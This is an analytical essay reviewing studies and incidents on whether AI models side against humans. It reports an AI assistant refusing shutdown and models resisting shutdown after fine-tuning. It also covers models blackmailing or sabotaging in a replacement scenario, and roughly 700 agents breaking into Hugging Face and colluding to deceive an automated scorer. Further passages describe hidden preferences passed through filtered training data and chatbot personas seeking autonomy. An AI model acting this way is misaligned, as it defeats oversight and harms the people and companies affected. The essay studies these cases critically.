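The most direct attempt to train a model against humanity is in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched automatically for small datasets that read like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour on an unrelated subject. One of their eight target behaviours was "pro-Trisolaran". In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the Trisolarans are a technologically advanced people from another planet who plan to take over the Earth, and some humans want to help them.

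A model counts as pro-Trisolaran if it would rather submit to or cooperate with a more advanced civilisation than defend humanity's survival or independence. The researchers tested this with 75 questions. Most simply describe a dilemma, others make it concrete, and four require the model to pick a side. Another model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of the behaviour) to 1 (a clear case). Before fine-tuning, the small model the researchers used for their search averaged under 0.06.

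The researchers found more than 500 working datasets for each of the eight behaviours, each with about 150 examples. One method was especially good at producing natural-looking datasets for the Trisolaran preference. The researchers told a "teacher" model to favour the Trisolarans, then had it answer ordinary requests on other subjects. They deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the preference and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still picked up some of the preference. Presumably the teacher's preference slightly affects its choice of words in ways that neither a keyword search nor a model screening the answers can detect.

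This shows that a model can learn to side against humanity from text in which nobody discusses humanity. If a model with such an attitude ever writes much of another model's training data, filters like the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used might not catch the text that passes the attitude on. The result doesn't show that novels have this effect. The researchers deliberately selected the datasets that worked, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when they trained on the same data again.

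The pro-Trisolaran answers are also ambiguous. A model might give them because it doesn't count itself as human, or because it defers to whoever seems most powerful. The researchers' definition covers both cases. An assistant trained to be agreeable could easily be deferential in this way, and would then side with a strong human civilisation over a weak machine one. Varying which side was stronger, and whether the rivals were aliens or AIs, would show which kind of model the datasets had produced.

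Another of their results affects any study that uses resistance to shutdown as a sign of the stories' influence. They examined 64 of the datasets more closely and found that 67% made a model more likely to resist shutdown, although they had selected only eight for that purpose. The researchers think this happens because an unaltered model tends to answer questions about its own shutdown with a stock disclaimer, and fine-tuning on almost anything makes it more willing to engage with them. An experimenter who trained a model on robot stories and then saw it resist shutdown might therefore attribute to the stories an effect that fine-tuning on a few career tips could also have produced.

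### Tracing a refusal back to its sources

All these experiments train models on new text and observe the effects. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead started from a model's output and looked for the pretraining documents that made it likely. Their result is the one that Turner cited and Schoen disputed.

In principle, anyone could find out how much a document matters by adding it to the training text once more, training the model again and checking whether the answer in question had become more probable. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

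influence ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(document)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a text, and ∇ (the gradient) is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise that probability fastest. If the adjustments that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable, the influence is positive. H describes how sharply the model's overall error rises when its parameters move in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H, written H⁻¹, gives less weight to changes that would sharply raise the model's error on the rest of the training text. H is far too big to calculate exactly for a large model, and the paper's main technical achievement was an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

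The answer they traced came from a conversation in which a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning and wanted to continue for as long as possible.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. HAL, repaired after the events of *2001*, is counting down to the departure of the crew, who are about to leave him behind. The next most influential text described Schoen's man dying of thirst. A third text, found in a separate search for texts that shared words with the conversation, was also about a human. It is a comic but miserable account of chronic illness in which the writer's brain, stomach and bowels argue about getting through the day. The three texts share little wording with the assistant's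 answer, but each features someone who wants to carry on and may not be able to.

The most influential texts were very different for a model with only 810 million parameters. They included a history of Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution and an article about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". These texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had nothing to do with anyone's wish to live. Only the larger model connected the refusal to stories by their meaning, so studies of very small models may understate what fiction contributes.

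The top result is a scene in which HAL 9000 is friendly to the crew, though a reader who knew only the character's name would imagine the murders in *2001*. HAL says, "I enjoy working with human beings and have a stimulating relationship with them," and the scientist Chandra tells him that the crew enjoy working with him too. A crew member keeps his hand near the switch that would cut HAL off, but HAL threatens nobody and only asks why they have to go. If this text helped produce the assistant's refusal, the model copied a wish to survive from a machine that is fond of people.

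The ranking deserves some caution. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining text and considered only some of the network's parts. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the refusal, but they calculated the influences for the pretrained model, so the method could not detect any contribution from fine-tuning. They also found that influence is usually spread across many documents, so even the top few account for little of an answer. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The approximations introduce errors, and a change in a model's parameters doesn't always change what it does.

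Little can be concluded, then, from HAL ranking first and the thirsty man second. The mix of one machine and two humans is more believable, because *Story Imprinting* reached a similar result by training models on human characters. But both studies examine behavior that humans and machines can share. Tracing one of the statements that AI should enslave humans would be more informative about conflict stories.

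## Experiments on whether AI agents treat humans as an out-group

To test whether people favour their own group, psychologists divide strangers into two groups on a pretext, such as which of two abstract painters they prefer, and ask each person to share out rewards. People tend to give more to members of their own group, even though the division is arbitrary. Henri Tajfel made the method famous around 1970, and researchers now use versions of it on language models.

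Models show the same favouritism, but it is much less clear that they direct it against humans. When researchers told one group of AI agents (models set up to act on their own over many steps) that the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared. In another experiment, models leaned towards other AIs without significantly discounting what humans said.

### "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) reported the earliest large test in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had 77 models write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", then used another program to class each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. One model wrote that "we" were a group of talented young people, while another described "them" with an obscene insult.

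Chat models often could not continue a sentence from only "We are" or "They are", so they received longer instructions. For the 56 models that received only those two words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". The researchers then took sentences with the same openings from web pages of the kind developers use for pretraining. In those sentences, the odds were 68% and 70% higher, so the models had many examples of this bias to learn from.

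The researchers also fine-tuned several older models on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. After this training, the figures for these models rose from 86% to 361% and from 83% to 550%. When the researchers trained the small model GPT-2 on the same posts without any positive "we" sentences or negative "they" sentences, its bias stayed near its original level or fell below it. A fairly small set of sentences was evidently responsible for most of the increase.

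The "we" in these sentences is usually a company, a team or a political party, so the test doesn't show whom a chatbot counts as "us" when it speaks as an AI. Post-training also seems to weaken the bias, since models trained on people's preferences tended to show less of it. But in records of real conversations, the models' sentences still favoured "us", and the users' sentences were more hostile to "them" than the models' were.

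### Favours withheld

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) tested whether this bias also affects what models do. Each simulation had twenty agents, half given the meaningless label Kappa and half Tilon. At each turn, the program paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent chose one of six actions, such as paying a compliment, cooperating, criticising or doing nothing in particular. Each action changed the agents' trust in each other, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. For example, a compliment added 0.15 and criticism subtracted 0.15.

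Lee ran 360 simulations of 500 turns each with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. When the agents couldn't see their partners' labels, they trusted both groups equally. When they could, all six models favoured their own group. By the end, average trust was higher within groups than between them by 0.014 for OLMo and 0.100 for Qwen3, with the other models in between. The agents saw their trust scores at every turn, so a slight early preference could build on itself. Limiting how often agents could cooperate did not increase the bias, though it might have been expected to.

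Once the labels were visible, the models did fewer favours for the other group, but none of them criticised or gossiped more. Qwen3's agents cooperated 15.8 percentage points more often when their partner belonged to their own group, and took the neutral action 30.1 points more often when the partner didn't. The agents' hostile acts would therefore look normal to a developer who searched their records for them.

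These simulations included no humans, and the labels had no history. Lee thinks the models learned the behaviour from human writing, which is full of loyalty to one's own side and suspicion of the other.

### When the other group is human

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, made humans the other group. They created 64 agents and had each one divide points between two recipients by choosing one of thirteen columns in a table. Column 1 was best for the first recipient, column 13 was best for the second, and column 7 treated them equally. The agent received nothing and knew only which group each recipient belonged to.

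In one version of the table, column 1 gives the first recipient 19 points and takes 14 from the second. Column 7 takes 2 points from each, and column 13 is the reverse of column 1. An agent called Student 32, a member of Group A, chose column 7 when both recipients were in Group A and again when both were in Group B, explaining each time that this was fair. When the first recipient was in Group A and the second in Group B, it chose column 1, explaining that it wanted to support its own group member the most. This gave the Group A member 21 more points than column 7 would have, and the Group B member 12 fewer.

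An agent that cared only about the total might choose column 1 over column 7 (5 points instead of −4), but it would have no reason to prefer column 1 to column 13, at the other end of the table, which has the same total. The researchers also used tables in which the other side lost as many points through favouritism as the first recipient gained, or about twice as many. The agents still favoured their own group, even where that lowered the total.

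The next table shows the average column chosen when the two recipients came from different groups. When both came from the same group, the averages ranged from about 6.5 to 7.2, close to the equal split.

| Other side's loss for each point gained | Both groups are agents | Other group described as human | Belief that they are human undermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
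| One point | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

The bias disappeared when the agents were told that the other group was entirely human. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which restrains their habit of favouring their own side. Over repeated rounds, the bias among agents grew, whereas with a human group the choices moved closer together.

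The suppression can be undone, because it depends on the agent believing that the humans are real. The bias returned only after the researchers tampered with the agents' beliefs, and a basic safeguard against this brought the choices back to the middle. Wang and colleagues describe the bias as returning when an agent is uncertain, but they don't report a test of agents that were simply unsure, such as a customer-service bot that can't tell whether a message comes from a person or another program.

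An agent that thinks the "humans" are simulated is treating them as it treated other agents, so it hasn't turned against humanity. This is still a safety problem, because a real person treated the same way would lose just as many points. However, it is nearly the reverse of *R.U.R.*, where the robots kill people because they know their victims are human.

The set-up also makes it hard to attribute the result to solidarity among machines. The agents were told they were boarding-school pupils with names and hobbies, and Student 32 called the recipient it favoured "my classmate". The only model the researchers name is GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A stronger model that was explicitly told it was an AI might show more bias or less.

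### Whose wrong answer a model believes

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models that they were AIs. They gave twelve open models questions with one correct answer, from comparing the lengths of lines to science and logic. Seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model switched from its own answer to theirs. With no labels, models switched 13.3% of the time.

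The researchers then labelled the participants in three ways. They told some models that they were in the blue group and that the other participants were blue or green. They told other models which model family each participant belonged to, or whether each participant was an AI assistant or a human.

| Labels | Followed a wrong majority from its own group | Followed a wrong majority from the other group |
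|---|---|---|
| Blue and green groups | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Models followed other AIs more than unlabelled participants. They followed participants labelled as human slightly less than unlabelled ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to defer to people, which may protect humans from the treatment other out-groups get. Or the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, so the human label added no information.

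The difference between the groups is 5.6 percentage points for AIs and humans but 12.2 points for blue and green. If conflict stories were the main source of group bias, we would expect the AI-human difference to be larger, because there is no comparable body of fiction about war between blue and green language models. Models may also have followed the AI because an AI assistant can reasonably be expected to be better at physics than a random volunteer.

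In classic experiments, one ally greatly reduces conformity in people. But when a model's own group was wrong and a lone dissenter from the other group gave the right answer, the model followed its group even more often, 21.4% of the time on average across the three kinds of label. The increase was smallest when the groups were labelled as AIs and humans. A person who corrects a team of AI agents might therefore make them slightly more likely to follow their group's wrong answer, at least if they answer immediately. When asked to reason first, the models followed an unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time, and the labels had little effect.

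### When favouritism has a price

In Wang and Lee's experiments, agents lost nothing by favouring their own group. Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that this makes labels look much more powerful than they are. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in groups with arbitrary names. In one version of the experiment, an agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In the second, it could also keep points for itself.

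The labels alone made GPT-4.1 mini give its own group's member 6.23 more points than the other recipient when it could not keep any points for itself. The gap fell to 1.84 points when it could. All twelve models with a large label effect in the first version showed a much smaller one in the second. Chen suggests that choosing between two groups, with no points of its own at stake, invites a model to act out its membership. This is close to the role-play account by Shanahan and colleagues, since a model told that it belongs to the blue team and asked to divide a prize may write what a blue team member in a story would do.

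Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, hardly responded to the labels and split the points almost evenly in both versions. Lee's and Wang's results may therefore apply more to small or older models than to the agents companies now deploy.

Chen also gave the agents invented records of how their groups had behaved in ten earlier rounds, and these mattered more. If the records showed each group favouring itself, most models did the same. If everyone had shared equally, the favouritism nearly disappeared, and if an agent's own group had favoured the other group, the agent did too. Even Astra gave its own group's member 5.61 more points after reading a partisan record. Opus 5.5 was the exception, as it copied generosity to the other group but largely did not copy favouritism towards its own, with a difference of only 0.83 points.

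These records are in effect very short stories about two groups, and the models followed the examples in them. This is probably the best evidence in these experiments that a narrative can change which side a model takes. But the model had the record in its context, as an account of its own group's conduct, which is a much stronger prompt than a novel among the billions of pages in its pretraining data.

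In some of the invented continuations, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This mistreatment had no consistent effect across the models. GPT-4o favoured its own group more, as readers of liberation stories would expect, but GPT-5.1 favoured it less. Most of the stronger models also judged individuals by their own records, giving more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. An AI that judged humans this way would resemble Data in *Star Trek*.

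### Preferring text written by models

A model could disadvantage humans without being told that any were involved. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films, where a person had described one option and a language model had described the other. The models consistently tended to pick the option that a model had described. People who judged the same kinds of descriptions had a weaker preference for the model-written ones, so better writing alone probably doesn't explain the models' choices. The researchers warned that future AI systems could discriminate against humans as a class.

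This preference could do real harm, for instance if a company used a model to screen job applications and it kept choosing the ones a chatbot had polished. But the model may be favoring a style of writing rather than showing loyalty to other AIs. It has learned to produce a certain kind of prose and may rate that prose as clearer or more professional, much as a longtime newspaper editor may prefer articles in the house style without knowing who wrote them. In that case, a person who wrote like a chatbot would benefit as much as another model.

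Swapping the labels would help to tell these explanations apart. If a model preferred a human's description because it was falsely labelled as AI-written, the supposed author would matter. If it still chose the chatbot's prose, style would be the better explanation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used false labels in a related experiment, in which agents could see each other's model family. The agents formed factions because of the visible labels, not because of recognisable writing styles, but those factions divided one kind of AI from another rather than AIs from humans.

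### Telling an AI that its colleagues trust it

A grievance involves a relationship as well as a belief about groups, and researchers can vary how they describe that relationship. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) varied the description in a version of Anthropic's blackmail test.

The title comes from *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which Clarke explains why HAL killed the crew. HAL had orders both to report information truthfully and to hide the mission's purpose, and he would no longer have to lie if the crew were dead. Hryszko thinks chatbots face a similar conflict. Developers reward them for pleasing users but also train them to suspect that users might be trying to trick them. On this theory, a chatbot appeases people until that stops working, then tries to coerce them.

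Hryszko added one of three short texts to the AI's instructions. The neutral text gave facts about the company. The trusting one said that the AI had worked with the team for 18 months and that colleagues valued its judgement. The distrustful one said that staff had doubts about AI and that a coming review would decide its future. The goal, emails and available actions stayed the same. Hryszko ran each model 200 times with each text, and another model judged whether the tested model's actions were coercive. Coercive actions included blackmail, sabotage and espionage.

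| Model | Neutral text | Trusting text | Distrustful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trusting text more than halved coercion by Gemini. The other models rarely or never coerced anyone, so the experiment couldn't show much change in their conduct, but their written reasoning did change. Claude's reasoning included strategic calculation in 80% of runs with the neutral text and 40% with the trusting one, while moral considerations rose from 57% to 87.5%. In a second experiment, Gemini's coercion fell from 42% to 20% when it could reason privately before acting. When it couldn't, coercion fell only from 42.4% to 35%, which could have been chance.

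Hryszko predicted that distrust would increase coercion, but for Gemini it did not. This result does not fit the theory or the idea that models respond to hostility as a wronged android would. But even in the neutral version, the AI learned that the company planned to replace it, so a few more doubts about AI may have had little further effect.

Only the trusting text told the AI that it was not being tested, and that line alone might have changed Gemini's behaviour. In the original study, however, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning. If Gemini is similar, the extra line should have made the result look weaker. A better comparison would include the line in all three texts or in none.

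The result is encouraging for developers because a few sentences are easy to add. But the text describes one team's trust in one assistant, and a model can avoid blackmailing colleagues it likes and still have a low opinion of humans in general. Trust also makes blackmail a less natural continuation of the story, so a model with no attitude toward humans might still write a loyal employee instead of a bitter one. Repeating the experiment with AIs as some of the trusting colleagues would show whether it mattered that the colleagues were human.

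### Ordinary group bias as a rival source

The experiments with invented labels show that models can take sides without any story about machines. The labels, Kappa and Tilon, have no associated novels, films or history of oppression. Human writing about rival nations, parties and football clubs could therefore be enough to teach a model to favour whichever group it belongs to. If a developer then told the model that it was an AI among humans, the same tendency might lead it to treat humans as the out-group.

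AI agents can develop a group bias from experience, without reading any text. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* studied agents that started with no knowledge and learned from images and rewards alone. These agents developed biases based on colour because they came to associate familiar patterns with reward. Good experiences with the other colour could overcome the bias, although unlearning it took longer than learning it. Such agents are very different from chatbots.

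Conflict stories could still matter in a way these experiments would miss. The researchers usually told the model which group it was in, so they tested how it treats groups it is given, not how it would divide them itself. In an ordinary conversation, nobody assigns a chatbot to a group. A model could learn to favour its own group from human writing, and learn from stories about robots that its group is machines. Removing either the habit or the idea might then reduce bias against humans.

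Researchers could separate the two sources by training four versions of a model from scratch. The first would learn from ordinary text, the second from text without partisan writing about human groups, the third from text without stories of conflict between humans and machines, and the fourth from text without either. Each version would then divide points between blue and green agents, between people of different nationalities, and between AIs and humans, and could keep some for itself. The researchers would test each version before and after post-training, in case deference to people was hiding a bias.

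A useful measure would be how much more a model favours AIs over humans than it favours one meaningless group over another:

extra bias against humans = (AI–human difference) − (blue–green difference)

In the models that Soffer and colleagues tested, the AI–human difference was 5.6 percentage points and the blue–green difference was 12.2, so the models discounted humans 6.6 points less than they discounted a group defined by colour. If partisan human writing is the main source of this bias, removing it from the training data should shrink both differences, and removing stories about human–machine conflict should change little. If those stories matter, removing them should reduce the AI–human difference but not the blue–green one.

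Training four models from scratch is expensive, and the material would be hard to separate with filters, since the robots' leaflet in *R.U.R.* is partisan writing too. Fine-tuning a model on several hundred conflict stories would be cheaper. Researchers could write each story in two versions with the same plot, grievances and ending, one setting robots against humans and the other setting two invented nations against each other. If both versions made a model equally biased against humans, the bias would come from stories about group conflict in general. If the robot version had a larger effect, something specific to the machines would be adding to the bias. A third set, in which robots and humans quarrel as individuals but never divide into sides, would show whether the extra effect came from the robots' conduct or from the division into sides.

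## What deployed chatbots and agents have said and done about humans

Chatbots and agents in public use run without the controls of a laboratory test of group bias. Users ask leading questions, owners write the personalities, and readers share the strangest results. In three well-known cases, AI personas talked about freedom or rights, but people heavily shaped what they said. In a fourth, agents broke into another company's computers, and investigators found hardly any sign that the agents were hostile to people.

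### Sydney and its shadow self

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft began letting the public try its Bing search engine's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney. Nine days later, Kevin Roose described a long conversation with it in his New York Times column *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023).

The two-hour conversation started mildly. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot said that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry", and that it refused to make jokes about people's religion or ethnicity. Roose then asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. Pirate Wires reports that the chatbot said it didn't think it had an ego or a psyche and was "just a chat mode", but Roose urged it to imagine a shadow self anyway. In his own account, which The Irish Times also published as *I’m deeply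 frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), the chatbot answered that if it had a shadow self, it would be tired of "being controlled by the Bing team" and would want to be free, powerful and alive. TheBlaze quotes more of the answer, including a complaint about "being used by the users". The chatbot later dropped the subject, saying that it didn't want to imagine destructive acts any more.

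In its complaint about the Bing team, the chatbot blamed one company's staff and customers, not humans in general, though the complaint sounds like a liberation story. It also told Roose that it loved him, that he should leave his wife and that it wanted to become human, which would be an unlikely wish for a machine that thought of humans as the enemy.

Roose had chosen the subject, supplied the idea of a hidden dark side and kept asking after the chatbot demurred. He admitted that he had pushed it "out of its comfort zone", in a passage reposted by trevor (2023) in *Microsoft's Bing AI*. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compares the exchange to improvised theatre, in which performers accept what a partner proposes and build on it. Pirate Wires speculates that the request may have led the chatbot to search the web for stories about AIs with secret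 motives, including recent reports about Sydney. If so, the stories were in the chatbot's context during the conversation, and it need not have learned from them in pretraining.

Leading questions don't explain all of these remarks, though. Roose had not asked for a declaration of love, and wrote that it came "out of nowhere". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that other users met a hostile Sydney months before the public launch. The chatbot used the words in that title against a user who wanted to report it. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, used another of its lines as a headline: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." This resembles the self-defence rule that Sermanet and colleagues' model derived from *R.U.R.*, but in both exchanges the chatbot was addressing one person. These remarks show that it could be defensive and spiteful without a journalist's prompting,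 but not that it had a view of humanity.

### Moltbook and its human authors

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion about crustaceans, discussing their own consciousness and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

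The agents mostly ran on a program called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Its owner can also tell it to post at any moment. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this difference to estimate which accounts people were steering. For every account with at least five posts, Li calculated how much the gaps between posts varied:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

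An account that posts at regular intervals scores near 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was acting on its own, and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1, and the rest fell in between. Li also examined the origins of six viral themes, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. The manifestos against humanity came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of human prompting.

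Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that a security failure let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

Li's percentages count accounts, not posts, and the timing test can misclassify agents in both directions. The site went offline for 44 hours in the middle of the study. If the calculation included that gap, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for two weeks would score just over 1 and be classed as human-influenced. The test could also class an agent as autonomous because it posted on a perfect schedule, even if its owner had given it a rebel's personality in SOUL.md, the file where owners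 describe their agents' personalities.

Li found some support for the method when the site came back online and every owner had to log in again. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This is what one would expect if people were watching those accounts closely.

Posts hostile to humans seem to have been a small part of the site, though the available figures measure mood and subject rather than hostility. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts from the site's first twelve days. A program classed 66.6% of them as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative. Another program identified anger as the main emotion in only 63 posts, compared with about a tenth of all posts for curiosity. Much of the discussion was about cryptocurrency, memory, consciousness and the site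 itself, but two of the more than sixty topics were about relations between AIs and humans. Typical words in those two included "autonomy" and "understanding".

The lack of anger doesn't rule out an us-versus-them view, because a calm essay on why machines should replace people would count as neutral. Liberation themes did appear, and Brach and colleagues cite a study that found agents using them to persuade other agents to drop their safety rules. The agents who used these themes need not have wanted freedom themselves.

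*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), an analysis of the site's first three and a half days, describes the agents' common phrase "my human" as having no parallel in ordinary social media. The phrase separates the speaker from humans, as a conflict story does, but it refers to the person the agent works for. But dog owners online use "my human" in the same way when they write jokes in the dog's voice, so a model could have learned the phrase from them rather than from stories about robots.

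Researchers disagree about whether to treat the posts as written by machines. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no humans take part in the interactions. Neither the phrase analysis nor *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) could verify that agents had written the posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs* also found that a few accounts made most of the claims about identity, so a reader who saw many posts about what AIs are might have been reading a handful of accounts. The busiest author in its sample posted 6,384 times in 15 days.

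### Personas that awakened

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, describes chatbot personas that told users they had become self-aware. Lopez searched Reddit and other sites by hand, recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, usually its GPT-4o model, and they became common in April 2025.

The cases tended to follow the same course. A user reported that the chatbot had awakened, often after pasting in a "seed", a short text that others had shared to bring out such a persona. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked even on a newer model. The user and the persona then presented themselves online as a pair they called a dyad. They posted manifestos, shared more seeds and sometimes campaigned for AI rights. Many personas wrote obsessively about "the Spiral", a half-religious symbol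 of self-awareness and unity among AIs.

Some of this resembles a liberation story. The personas asked for autonomy and rights, and some users drew up bills of rights with them. The personas also expressed dread of losing their memory of a chat when it ended, and often called this feeling an "ache". Lopez doesn't know of any earlier fiction that describes such a feeling, and takes this as a possible sign that it is real. But fictional androids lost their memories long before chatbots did, as in *Westworld*, and Roy Batty in *Blade Runner* dies lamenting that his memories will vanish. A model could have learned the idea from fiction, even if the word "ache" was new.

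The personas differed most from fictional androids in how they treated people. They wanted friendship and often called the user a friend, brother or lover. Some called the user "Flamebearer", meaning someone who looks after the AI's inner flame. Their in-group was therefore a human and an AI together, and the outsiders were people who did not believe in the awakening. This relationship is closer to that of Picard and Data in *Star Trek* than to that of Dolores and the guests she shoots in *Westworld*.

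Some personas wrote plans to replace present-day civilisation. Lopez found these silly and wondered whether they were role play. Two personas once switched to an encoding that their users probably could not read. When Lopez decoded the messages, she found commitments to preserving life and avoiding violence. This is mildly reassuring, because personas might speak more freely about humans in messages their users cannot read. However, anyone can decode the text with a common tool.

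These personas may be friendly partly because of how they spread. A persona reached Reddit only if a user liked it enough to copy its words there. One that was hostile to its user would usually have disappeared when the user closed the chat, so a collection of Reddit posts would contain few hostile personas even if they were common. A persona that allies itself with its user also doesn't necessarily benefit them. Lopez calls most of the personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs, and in the worst cases users lost touch with reality.

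Commenters on her post questioned how much came from the chatbots. One compared a language model to a curved mirror that enlarges a person's half-formed ideas and reflects them back. Lopez's evidence partly supports this, since the few personas that opposed the Spiral seemed to be copying their users' opinions. She still thinks the models contributed a good deal, because users with very different interests ended up posting about the same things. Shared seeds or many people using the same model could explain some of that similarity.

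Humans also applied liberation stories to AIs. In a discussion of *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, one commenter opposed research into keeping AIs obedient because it would make them "more slavelike". A chatbot that agreed with this commenter would soon sound like a fictional android rebelling against humans.

### The agents that wanted a passing score

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working separately on hacking exercises, but had found a way to exchange messages. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents attacked.

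In each exercise, an agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Some exercises were accidentally impossible. The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

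METR had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and list their apparent reasons. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
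| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, so the exact numbers could be wrong. Still, the agents showed so little sign of resenting humans that any resentment would have had to be very well hidden. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding anything from people.

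The agents showed something like group loyalty. They called each other "peers" and the whole group a "collective", and some risked failing their own exercises to test ideas that could help the others. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, notes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they pressed each other to make these sacrifices "in a very human way". Hardly any agents considered warning a human about what was happening, and none did, though a few raised concerns on the message board.

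The group had little in common with the army in *R.U.R.*, however. Its members had similar exercises and faced the same obstacle, which would be enough to lead people to work together too. One agent considered using a hacked account to email a real researcher and ask for access to data. It first sought the group's consent, and another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person. The agents mostly treated humans as irrelevant to the task, but occasionally as people with interests to respect.

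Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any earlier publicly documented case of its kind. If conflict stories were the main cause of dangerous behavior, we would expect a case this serious to show some sign of them, such as anger at OpenAI or a wish to be free. Instead, the agents were trying to pass a test, and an agent trained to score highly could develop that goal without reading any fiction.

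The case is weaker evidence about other effects of the stories. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, and an agent's written reasoning can omit some of the causes of its behaviour. Stories might have made it easier for the agents to think of themselves as a collective. They could also affect how a chatbot talks about humans without contributing to an attack like this one. Counting harmful incidents is a poor way to measure hostility, since these agents did serious harm without being hostile.

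### Four explanations for the same words

When a chatbot appears to say "I want to be free", it may be imitating a fictional android or agreeing with a user who has suggested that it feels trapped. A person may also have written the line. Even if the model generated it, it may be a very rare answer that someone thought worth sharing.

These explanations overlap. A user who has seen *Blade Runner* may ask a chatbot whether it dreams of escape, and a model that continues the conversation plausibly will answer in the film's style, so both the user's question and the model's imitation shape the answer. Text written by a person is even harder to distinguish from a model's imitation of fiction, because people who invent a speech for a rebellious machine have usually learned how such machines talk from the same films. A close resemblance to fiction therefore doesn't show that a model produced the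 text, let alone that the model's training caused the resemblance.

Roose's newspaper published his whole conversation, so anyone can see how much he prompted the chatbot. But Lopez found only a few transcripts showing how a persona began, and manifestos on Reddit seldom come with the conversations that led to them.

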